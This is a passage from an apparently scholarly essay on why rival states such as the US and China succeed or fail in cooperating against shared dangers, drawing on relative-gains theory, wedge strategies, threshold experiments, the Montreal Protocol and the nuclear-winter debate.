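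Research on civil wars is just as divided. The Korbel School's *A Silver Lining* (2021) finds that storms, floods and wildfires tend to prolong them. Lawfare's *How Climate Change and Natural Disasters Provide Opportunities for Conflict Resolution* argues that mediators are more likely to succeed when a disaster has weakened the fighters, citing the Indonesian province of Aceh. Rebels there made peace with the government the year after the tsunami of December 2004 devastated the province, although the two sides had been in contact before the tsunami. It also killed some 35,000 people in Sri Lanka, where full-scale civil war resumed in 2006.

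### COVID-19 and the question of blame

China and the United States expanded their cooperation on disease after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and in 2014 both sent medical staff to fight Ebola in West Africa. Yet they quarrelled after a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, although it threatened both countries and, unlike an enemy state, could not deliberately exploit their differences.

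The United States offered in early January 2020 to send experts to China, but China let in only two Americans, as part of a WHO mission in February. In March a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, and President Donald Trump began calling it "the Chinese virus". G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement that month because the United States wanted it to say "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to pass a resolution on the pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the WHO. Trump accused the WHO of favouring China and began withdrawing the United States from it.

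People can look for someone to blame even for a virus, and the American and Chinese governments blamed each other. De Jaegher and Hoyer's model suggests one motive. If people cooperate more readily against an enemy, a government gains by letting them think they may be facing one. Blaming a foreign rival might therefore have helped either government at home, while making it harder for the two to work together. Both also had other motives, since Trump was running for re-election and Chinese leaders had to answer for the early cover-up in Wuhan.

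Nobody could blame a rival for smallpox in this way, because it had been killing people for centuries. The Soviet Union and the United States also needed each other's contributions to eradicate smallpox, whereas in 2020 the United States and China could each develop a vaccine for their own people and offer spare doses to friendly countries. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. COVID-19 also spread within weeks, during a trade war, while the smallpox campaign could proceed slowly for seven years before the United States fully joined. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

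The United States and China kept quarrelling over covid-19 after the emergency ended. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that the virus was more likely to have come from a laboratory than from nature. That April China published a paper suggesting that it might have originated in the United States. Joe Biden had cancelled the American withdrawal from the WHO, but Trump ordered another on his return to office, and it took effect in January 2026. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement with China's support but without American participation. The two governments have done more about fentanyl, an opioid that Mexican gangs often make from Chinese chemicals. In late 2025 China tightened its controls on exports of those chemicals, and Trump halved a tariff that he had imposed over the drug. They were trading concessions over a drug that mainly harmed Americans,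 rather than acting together against a shared danger.

### Climate talks as a bargaining chip

China and the United States together produce about two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, most of which would exist without their rivalry. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national climate targets, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement the following year. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, and Biden rejoined it in 2021.

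Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, hoped to keep climate separate from other disputes, but in September 2021 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. Two months later, at the climate conference in Glasgow, the two countries nevertheless agreed to set up a working group. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by holding military exercises and suspending climate talks and cooperation on several other matters.

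The talks resumed after Biden met Xi in Bali that November. A year later, in the Sunnylands statement, both governments supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and promised that their next national targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane. The working group met in 2024 but lapsed when Trump returned to office. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that climate change was a "con job", and the next day Xi promised to cut China's emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement again and Trump ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the agreement was adopted, while China stayed in both.

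China's suspension of climate talks with the United States in 2022 probably did little direct harm to the climate. China kept building solar farms at home and added a record 217 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2023, for reasons that had more to do with industry and energy security than with Washington. Beijing could stop talking for three months to punish the United States over Taiwan because the pause was unlikely to do much harm and no enemy could exploit it. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists did face such an enemy, and with Japanese troops in the country they did not formally end their united front even after the ambush of 1941.

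## Relative gains and unequal exposure

China could suspend climate talks in 2022 because the pause did it little harm. A state may also reject a measure that would make it safer, because the measure would help its rival more. Relative gains are what one state gains from cooperation compared with what its rival gains. Around 1990, scholars argued at length about how much they matter. The question is especially important when a shared threat would hurt one rival more than the other, since a measure against the threat will usually help the more endangered state more.

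### Grieco's formula

Waltz thought that insecure states have to ask who gains more from a deal, as well as whether both sides gain, because the other side might use a larger gain to harm them later. Joseph Grieco developed the point in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a reply to liberal scholars who believed that international institutions could make cooperation work, largely by exposing cheats. Grieco thought that exposing cheats was not enough, because one state can come out stronger relative to the other even when both keep every promise in a treaty.

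He expressed a state's view of a deal as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. We can assume the state accepts the deal if U is above zero. If k is 0, the state considers only its own gain. If k is 1, each unit of the rival's lead cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco expected k to stay above zero even between allies.

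Suppose a disaster would cost state A 100 and state B 40. A joint measure would cut the chance of the disaster by 10 percentage points and cost each state 3.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the disaster | 100 | 40 |
| Benefit of cutting its chance by 10 points | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of the measure | 3 | 3 |
| Gain | 7 | 1 |
| Gain if A also pays B 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a payment, the measure is worth 1 − 6k to B, so B refuses once k exceeds 1/6. Even a slight concern about the gap would make B reject a measure that leaves it better off, and A would also miss out on its gain of 7.

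Grieco's written argument was stricter than his formula. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes him as saying that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it thinks its partners are gaining relatively more. But if a state gains 25, its rival gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout treats this as a fault in the formula, but the formula may be more realistic than the written argument, since states do sign agreements that benefit others more.

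### Paying the rival to agree

If A pays B 3, each gains 4 and B has no reason to object, however high its k. The payment has to be close to 3 only if the states care a great deal about the gap. When k is 1 for both, any payment from about 1.7 to 4.3 satisfies them. When k is 5, the range is about 2.6 to 3.4.

Fearon argues that relative gains can block a deal only if two conditions both hold. The states must be unable to promise credibly that they won't use their gains to extract more later, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power between them. He criticizes people who stress relative gains for not explaining when the second condition holds. Grieco replies that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely solve this problem through bargaining.

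Grieco is probably right about how states behave, but his answer does not explain why they fail to agree on a payment. One likely reason is bluffing, since A benefits from hiding how frightened it is. Fearon also mentions that cautious states may prefer no agreement if they cannot predict how any division of the gains will turn out. A's voters may also object to paying an enemy, and B may spend the money on weapons.

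In 1991, the United States began paying to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. The programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, mostly provided equipment and services, which were harder to divert than cash. Some members of Congress still complained that the aid let Russia spend more of its own money on new weapons. The United States continued the programme despite these complaints, but the Cold War was over by then.

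### When a rival's lead is dangerous

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when more than two states are competing. Suppose a deal would give A 2 and B 5. If B is A's only rival, the gap is 3 and A refuses once k exceeds 2/3. But if A has ten equally important rivals and the other nine gain nothing, its rivals gain 0.5 on average. A gains more than that, so it accepts no matter how high its k is. If A refused, it might fall behind the states that cooperated.

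Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less if the states are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game introduced earlier supports him. In that game, a state that cheats a cooperative rival ends up 4 ahead, so a concern about relative gains makes cheating more tempting. A state is tempted to cheat once its k exceeds 0.25 when the common danger D is 2, but k must exceed 2.25 when D is 10. A graver danger therefore makes relative gains less of an obstacle but does not remove them.

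Snidal's argument about numbers offers little reason to expect cooperation between two leading powers. If B accounts for 80 per cent of A's concern in the ten-rival example, the average gain weighted by that concern rises to 4, and A again refuses once k exceeds 1. Snidal accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states and may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. Grieco challenged some of Snidal's assumptions in 1993, and Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of numbers did not depend on them.

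Robert Powell questioned how both camps had framed the problem. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he traced the concern about relative gains to the constraints states face instead of treating it as a fixed preference. In a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steve Miller explains Powell's argument by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to its market. Likewise, a state that cares only about its own welfare has reason to worry about a rival's lead if the rival could use that lead to take something by force.

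On this view, k in Grieco's formula is what a state expects to lose later for each unit of its rival's lead. Suppose A could use each unit of its lead to take 0.5 from B. The joint measure leaves A ahead by 6, so B would gain 1 now but lose 3 later, and would be right to refuse. If A would lose more in a war than it could win, B has little to fear from A's lead and can accept.

American policy towards China fits Powell's account better than a single, fixed k. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, although the Chinese economy was growing much faster than the American one. In the same years it restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. American officials evidently worried more about some Chinese gains than others, and they grew more worried about most of them once China looked like a military equal.

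Miller goes further than Powell. Following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, he argues that all gains are relative because anything states might fight over can be divided. In 1993, for instance, China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. Since China had largely imposed that line in the war of 1962, India got less than it wanted. The argument works for land but less well for a common danger. Two states can both become less likely to suffer an epidemic, and they have to divide only the cost of preventing it.

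For two leading powers, Waltz and Grieco imply that cooperation will be hard on almost any subject, because each is the state most able to harm the other. In Lieshout's model, states are less sensitive to gaps when their capabilities differ greatly, so near equals should be the most sensitive. Powell's argument gives more reason to expect cooperation between rivals with nuclear weapons. If each could still retaliate after a surprise attack, neither can safely use a modest economic lead to conquer the other. But a new technology that endangered those weapons would make even a small lead frightening.

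Powell's version is also the most useful for explaining cases because it allows concern about relative gains to vary. The absence of a world government is constant, so it cannot explain why two rivals cooperate on one danger and not on another.

### What the safer state can do

When a threat would hurt one rival more than the other, the safer state may wait. If A loses 7 units for every year without an agreement and B loses only 1, B loses as much in seven years as A does in one. B may just hope that the danger will fade or that a cheaper remedy will turn up, without wishing A any harm or expecting anyone else to solve the problem.

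A state that passes the buck, by contrast, expects another state to do the work. If A could carry out the whole measure alone at a cost of 6, it would gain 4, and B would also gain 4 without contributing. A can threaten to do nothing unless B pays its share, but B need not believe the threat, since A would give up its gain of 4 by carrying it out. The result is the same as with the side payment, because A bears the full cost either way. Passing the buck leaves a danger unchecked when the other state cannot manage alone or when each state expects the other to act, but in this example A still has reason to act.

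In the 1930s, European governments made the mistake of leaving one another to confront Germany. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, ask why states that held back in the 1930s had rushed to help their allies in 1914. They note that a state may pass the buck to avoid the burden of fighting, or because it expects to grow relatively stronger while the others exhaust themselves.

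They argue that states pass the buck when their leaders believe that defence has the advantage. Such leaders expect others to stop an aggressor without help, and expect even a victorious aggressor to be weakened by the war. In 1914 most generals thought that quick offensives would win, so Russia attacked East Prussia before it was ready, to draw German troops away from France. By 1939 leaders remembered trench warfare and expected defence to have the advantage. Stalin said that March that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire.

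Both generations were almost exactly wrong about the military facts. The offensives of 1914 ended in stalemate, while in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks and had most of its army left to use against Stalin. Governments facing other dangers may be just as mistaken when they believe that they have plenty of time or that a rival can cope.

Christensen and Snyder doubt that ideology kept France and the Soviet Union apart, because republican France had allied with tsarist Russia before 1914. But unlike Stalin, the tsar had no party in the French parliament, so the comparison does not refute Haas's argument about fear of revolution at home. Both explanations probably apply, because leaders who disliked an ally could delay more comfortably if they also thought the French army would hold.

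Waltz argued that neither of two superpowers can pass the buck, since no smaller ally is strong enough to stop the other. This is reasonable if one superpower threatens the other. If something else threatens both, each can still try to leave the problem to its rival.

A safer state can also demand a lot in return for its help. A would give up almost 7 for B's cooperation, so B might demand 6.5. A would then gain 0.5 and B 7.5, and A would refuse if its own k exceeded 1/14. A safer state that bargains too hard can therefore give its rival the objection it might have had itself, that the other side gains more. Italy bargained successfully over its help in the First World War. It was formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914 and negotiated with both sides. In April 1915 Britain, France and Russia secretly promised it Austrian territory, and it entered the war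 on their side the next month.

In the most hostile case, the safer state welcomes its rival's trouble. In the example, B would lose 40 in the disaster but end up 60 better off relative to A. By Grieco's formula, the disaster is worth −40 + 60k to B, so B would welcome it if k exceeds 2/3. If k lies between 1/6 and 2/3, B would rather the disaster did not happen but won't contribute its share to prevent it. Stalin suspected his allies of something like welcoming the disaster when they kept postponing the second front.

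The formula probably overstates how often states want a disaster to strike a rival, because it leaves out the harm a weakened rival can cause. The United States had wanted a weaker Soviet Union for decades, yet it funded the Nunn–Lugar programme partly because it feared that a collapsing state would lose control of its nuclear weapons. A weakened country can also send refugees abroad or stop buying its neighbours' goods.

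A state that wants a reluctant rival's help needs to know why the rival is holding back. A rival that is only waiting may join if the measure requires less of it, and one that is bargaining may accept a better offer. A rival that wants the state weakened will refuse any measure that works, unless it also receives something that makes up for the state's recovery.

### How an enemy divides its opponents

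A common enemy can exploit unequal exposure. In the example, it could stop the joint measure by offering B a little more than 1 to abandon it, or less if B cared about A's larger gain. Winning over A instead would take more than 7. A policy meant to break up an alliance, or to prevent one from forming, is called a wedge strategy.

*Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) describes how states divide their opponents by making concessions to only some of them. A state on the defensive may conciliate a lesser threat so that it won't join the main one. An expansionist state may conciliate a potential opponent in the hope that it will change sides, stay out of the conflict or leave resistance to others.

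Britain tried a defensive wedge in 1938 when it agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, but Mussolini allied with Germany the following year. Hitler's offer to Stalin in August 1939 was an expansionist wedge, and it worked. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, argues that a wedge works best when the concessions are credible, and that a state's existing alliances can hinder it. For example, Britain's promise to defend Poland limited what it could offer Stalin.

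Crawford's earlier article *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* examines Britain's successful effort to keep Spain out of the Second World War. The Spanish dictator, Francisco Franco, owed his victory in the civil war partly to German and Italian help, but he did not join their side. The Royal Navy could cut off Spain's imports of food and fuel, and Britain let through enough to make neutrality worthwhile. Crawford concludes that Spain would have entered the war without this policy. Franco had also asked Hitler for French colonies in Africa, but Hitler would not promise them because he wanted France's cooperation, so Germany's competing offer was weak.

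Crawford thinks rewards generally divide opponents better than threats do, since threats tend to push them together. Yasuhiro Izumikawa objects that states have often used threats to divide opponents. He argues that they usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when a coalition against them seems gravely dangerous. Whether a state uses rewards or threats, the safer partner in the opposing coalition is freer to leave. This was the basis of Mao's complaint about the Americans in 1975.

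A state can use even an arms agreement to divide its opponents. Britain, France and Italy formed a common front against German rearmament in April 1935. Two months later, without properly consulting the other two, Britain signed a separate treaty allowing Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. The treaty gave Britain a limit on German shipbuilding, but it also helped Germany by causing a quarrel among its opponents.

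The same suspicion affects diplomacy today. Elizabeth Lee's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022) summarises a seminar at which Crawford and other analysts discussed Chinese and Russian efforts to weaken American alliances. If a rival has a record of such efforts, a state's allies may distrust the rival's offer to cooperate against a common danger, even when the offer is sincere.

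### When both would be destroyed

If a danger would destroy both rivals, relative gains might seem irrelevant, since ruined states have no balance of power left to protect. Lieshout similarly argues that a state will join an alliance that saves it from certain destruction by an enemy, even if it hates the idea that its partner will gain far more. He thinks Grieco neglected that a state also compares a deal with what will happen without one.

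The argument is correct about the disaster itself. Suppose the disaster would now cost A and B 100 each, and the measure still cuts its chance by 10 percentage points and costs each state 3. Each then gains 7. Because their gains are equal, neither objects, whatever its k.

But the measure may cost one state more than the other. Suppose it requires both to close certain factories, and B has more of them, so B pays 8 while A still pays 3. A then gains 7 and B gains 2, and B refuses if k exceeds 0.4. The disaster would hurt both equally, so the whole gap comes from the cost of preventing it. A payment of 2.5 from A to B would close the gap, though the usual difficulties of paying a rival would apply.

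B's objection weakens as the measure becomes more effective. If the measure cut the chance of disaster by 50 points, k would have to exceed 8.4 for B to refuse. If it turned certain destruction into certain safety, k would have to exceed 18.4, and few governments can care that much about relative position. Lieshout describes this last case, and his argument is convincing there. Most proposals reduce a danger by much less. Even if the disaster were a hundred times worse, a measure that cut its chance by a tenth of a percentage point would bring each state the same benefit of 10, and B could again refuse at a k just above 0.4.

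Governments also have to deal with each other if the disaster never happens. Suppose its chance is 20 per cent without the measure and 10 per cent with it. In eight cases out of ten, the disaster would not have happened even without the measure, and B would have given up 8 while its rival gave up 3. Both governments have to decide while survival is still more likely, so their relative power matters to them, even though it would be meaningless if both were destroyed.

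A state that does more to prevent a disaster might also end up stronger. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can help stop an epidemic, but it can also help make weapons. Likewise, in Niou and Zeigler's model, an ally can turn its arms on its partner. A rival may therefore object to a joint measure because the other side would pay for most of it and keep the skills and equipment.

The superpowers' agreements of 1972 are a good test, since by then each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Their interim agreement on offensive missiles let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. Nixon accepted this partly because the United States was ahead in bombers and warheads. The Senate approved the agreement but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower levels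 of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The gap in missiles did not prevent an agreement, which fits Powell's view that a lead matters less when it is hard to use. But many senators still cared about the numbers, even though neither country could have survived a war as a functioning state.

The order in which states make concessions can also shift the balance of power between them. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the Americans kept their lead. The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, which would have ended the American advantage before anyone could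 check what the Soviets were building. Both governments said they wanted to prevent an atomic war, but neither would accept the other's order of steps, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

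## Threats whose existence or size is disputed

In 1946 neither government doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, because the United States had already destroyed two. Governments often have much weaker evidence of a danger, such as a chemical theory, a computer model or a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist. Well-informed people may then disagree about how large the danger is or whether it exists. As a result, two rivals can fail to act against something that would badly hurt them both, without either being foolish.

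### Believing, and knowing that the rival believes

Rival states will cooperate against a common threat only if each government believes in the danger and knows that the other does too. They won't cooperate if either suspects that the other's warnings are a trick to make it give up something useful.

A government may take a warning quite seriously and still disregard it. In the earlier example of a race for a dangerous weapon, both states held back because racing did damage of 10 and the edge they could win was worth only 6. A government that sees a 50 per cent chance that the damage is real will count it as 5, which is less than 6, so it will race. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance is above 60 per cent. If both governments race and the danger turns out to be real, each ends at −20.

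Two governments may also both believe in a threat and still do nothing, because each doubts that the other believes in it. In the first game, a state facing a danger of 2 should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger will refuse, so a government that thinks its rival is only 40 per cent likely to believe in it will refuse too, and the rival may be reasoning the same way.

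A warning from a state that is behind in a race is weak evidence of a shared danger, because that state would like its rival to stop whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real. Its rival would always warn of a real danger, but would give the same warning four times in five if there were none. Hearing the warning raises the government's estimate only to about 56 per cent, so it keeps racing. Now suppose the rival also halts its own programme. If it would always both warn and halt when the danger was real, but would do so only one time in five otherwise, the estimate rises to 83 per cent.

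Rival states can disagree for a while even about the threat from an approaching army. In April 1941 Churchill sent Stalin a warning about German troop movements in the east. Stalin had similar reports from his own spies, but he suspected Britain of trying to drag him into its war and dismissed the warnings. The German attack on 22 June ended the dispute within hours. Britain and the Soviet Union could now see the evidence for themselves, and each knew that the other had seen it.

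An abstract danger rarely becomes obvious to everyone at once. The evidence may build up over decades in journals that few officials read, and each government may hear of the danger mainly from its own employees or from its rival. When experts disagree, as AI experts do about loss of control, a government can usually find a respectable one who supports the policy it already prefers.

### Experiments with uncertain dangers

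Laboratory games show how people respond when they don't know whether a disaster will happen, or how much they must do to prevent it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game played by students in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group had not collected €120 by the end, its members risked losing all the money they had left. When the chance of that loss was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten did so when it was 50 per cent, and none of ten when it was 10 per cent.

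The groups facing a 10 per cent risk had not obviously made a mistake, because a player who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20, while a player in a group where nobody paid would keep €36 on average. That average fell to €20 at the middle risk and €4 at the highest. Prevention clearly left players better off only when the risk was 90 per cent, and even then half the groups fell short, mostly by a little. A government that doubts a danger is in much the same position as the players who faced the lower risks.

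*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) separately tested uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be and uncertainty about how close it is. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges of their own contributions.

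Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss avoided the catastrophe. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the loss, which a spinning wheel would set between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided the catastrophe. For the remaining 20 groups, the wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, and for half of them it also set the loss. These 20 groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average. Sixteen of them bought so few that the catastrophe was certain. The other four still faced a probability of 80 per cent or more, and all four suffered the catastrophe.

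The collapse occurs because uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips, a player who withholds a fair share saves €6 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gets back 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 as a bonus. The group as a whole gains €2, so each player wants the others to buy.

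Players were also less truthful when they did not know the threshold. At least three-quarters of them contributed less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The groups that did not know it proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought about half as many chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation in this experiment because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was larger than the €6 fair share. In the race example, the damage might be zero, which brings the expected damage below the value of the edge. Governments can therefore cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a disaster would be, as long as it would be worth preventing under every plausible estimate.

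Reducing uncertainty about the threshold helps only when little uncertainty remains. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with narrower ranges for the threshold. Under the game's payoffs, a single player gains from buying the last chips only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. No group avoided the catastrophe when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but 40 per cent did when it was 145 to 155.

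A later experiment tested whether better information could help groups that had started out not knowing the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a version of Milinski's game, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the groups in two of the conditions unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

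| What groups knew about the threshold | Average collected | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, later $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, later $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrowest warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Success also rose from 30 to 70 per cent, but with so few groups, that rise could still be due to chance. Only a fifth of the groups given this warning collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

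Results from other studies are more mixed. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) found in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* that 256 Colombian fishers who faced thresholds in a game about a shared resource kept cooperating on average. People who live off a shared fishery may sustain cooperation better than students who have just met. A review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* found conflicting results on whether groups do worse when they don't know the odds, which is the usual situation with a disputed danger.

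Rival governments probably face a harder problem than any of these players did. An experimenter with no stake in the outcome described the danger to every player in the same words, so the players could assume that the others had heard the same thing, and they had no reason to suspect a trick.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers called this speculation, and over the next decade scientists repeatedly revised their estimates of the damage. Yet on 16 September 1987, 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by 1998. The Soviet Union signed that December.

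The treaty allowed for doubt by obliging states to act against harm "resulting or likely to result" from human activities (Central College, *Ozone Diplomacy*, 2019). Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that governments had accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick, 2005).

Many people credit the ozone hole with bringing about the 1987 controls on CFCs. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent, and satellite maps soon let anyone see the hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says this discovery spurred governments to agree to the controls. But when they signed, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and some blamed winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying through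 it that month, and NASA announced the evidence against CFCs two weeks after the signing. The hole probably made ministers pay attention to a theory they might otherwise have left to their scientists. Proof of its cause came in time to influence the much stricter controls of 1990, when the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

The low cost of acting did at least as much to make agreement possible. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, which said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would gain from controls even if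 the theory had only a one-in-fifty chance of being right.

Some governments and firms still suspected that the ozone scare was a manoeuvre. European producers feared that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and were using the scare to take over their markets. The Soviet Union was also concerned with relative gains. Its proposal of December 1986 (UNEP, *USSR Proposal for Article II*, 1986) would have capped world production and set national consumption limits according to population. This would have suited the Soviet Union, which had more people than the United States and used far fewer CFCs. The *Montreal Protocol* instead cut each country from its own 1986 level, but it met a Soviet demand by making an allowance for plants that a state had already begun or contracted for.

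The negotiators also avoided having to settle how large the danger was. Rowland wanted a 95 per cent cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, but most scientists were pleased that the parties could revise the cuts as new evidence came in. A government that doubted the worst forecasts could sign the first, modest version. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which put pressure on governments whether or not they believed in the chemistry. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that once the loss of trade exceeds what a country gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to.

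### Nuclear winter

American and Soviet scientists gave their governments a more frightening warning in 1983. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for months after a nuclear war. In their main case, a war using 5,000 megatons of explosives, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the result nuclear winter. Even 100 megatons dropped on cities might be enough to cause it, so a country that launched a successful surprise attack could starve along with its victim.

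In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan suggested that the danger began at a threshold somewhere between about 500 and 2,000 warheads, and he urged the superpowers to reduce their arsenals below it. As in the Magdeburg experiment, nobody knew where the threshold lay. Each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads, so cutting its arsenal by half would not bring it near the threshold.

Other scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. The first calculations treated the Earth as if it had no oceans or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included both, found summer cooling of roughly 12 °C over northern land, and suggested that "nuclear fall" was a better name than "nuclear winter". Such cooling could still have ruined harvests. In 1985 about 300 scientists from some 30 countries had concluded that famine after a large nuclear war might kill more people than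 the explosions. But newspaper readers could easily take the revision to mean that the scare was over.

Soviet scientists had joined the research from the start. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who had worked at a climate research centre in Colorado, returned to Moscow with a version of its model. He and Georgiy Stenchikov used it in 1983 to simulate the smoke in three dimensions, and Soviet scientists discussed the findings with Americans over a satellite link that November. In 1984 the two men, Thompson, Schneider and other Americans published a joint paper comparing their simulations. Experts in both countries therefore believed in the danger and knew that their counterparts did too.

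This didn't convince officials that the Soviet warnings were sincere. Moscow was then campaigning against the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. A 1985 study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency argued that Soviet scientists had contributed little of their own and that their government was using the theory as propaganda. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid that spring, and nobody has established what happened to him. A former Soviet intelligence officer later claimed that the KGB had promoted the theory. It may well have, but the idea came from Paul Crutzen and John Birks, two scientists working in the West who described the smoke problem in 1982.

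Evidence that nuclear winter changed policy is limited. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, told Congress in March 1985 that the effect was possible, but that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which the administration already favoured. Reagan had mentioned the danger in an interview the month before. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Russian models had been a great stimulus to act. His statement is some evidence of influence, but he was speaking in hindsight and had many other reasons for his policy. At the end of the 1980s the superpowers still had more than 50,000 warheads between them, many times Sagan's threshold.

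Scientists could measure ozone, but they could not test nuclear winter without a war. The nearest substitute came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt farming as far away as South Asia, but most of it stayed too low to do so. Supporters of the theory could reply that burning cities would behave differently, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Sagan's warning was also much harder to act on than the ozone warning, because a government that accepted his threshold had to give up most of the weapons its defence depended on, rather than change its refrigerators.

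### Persuading a divided country

Members of a government may disagree about a danger, and an election can replace those who believe in it with those who do not. Rachel Myrick's three studies found that threats from foreign states do little to unite Americans, which shows how hard it is to convince both parties at once. Such threats should be easier to explain to voters than threats identified through chemistry or computer models.

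The study of Congress covered 71 crises with 30 countries since 1873. Myrick used a computer program to predict each speaker's party from the words they used about a foreign country. The program's accuracy measures how differently the two parties spoke, from 50 percent (no difference) to 100 percent (complete difference). A crisis lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in one version of the analysis and by almost nothing in others. The unifying effect came mostly from a handful of crises before 1940.

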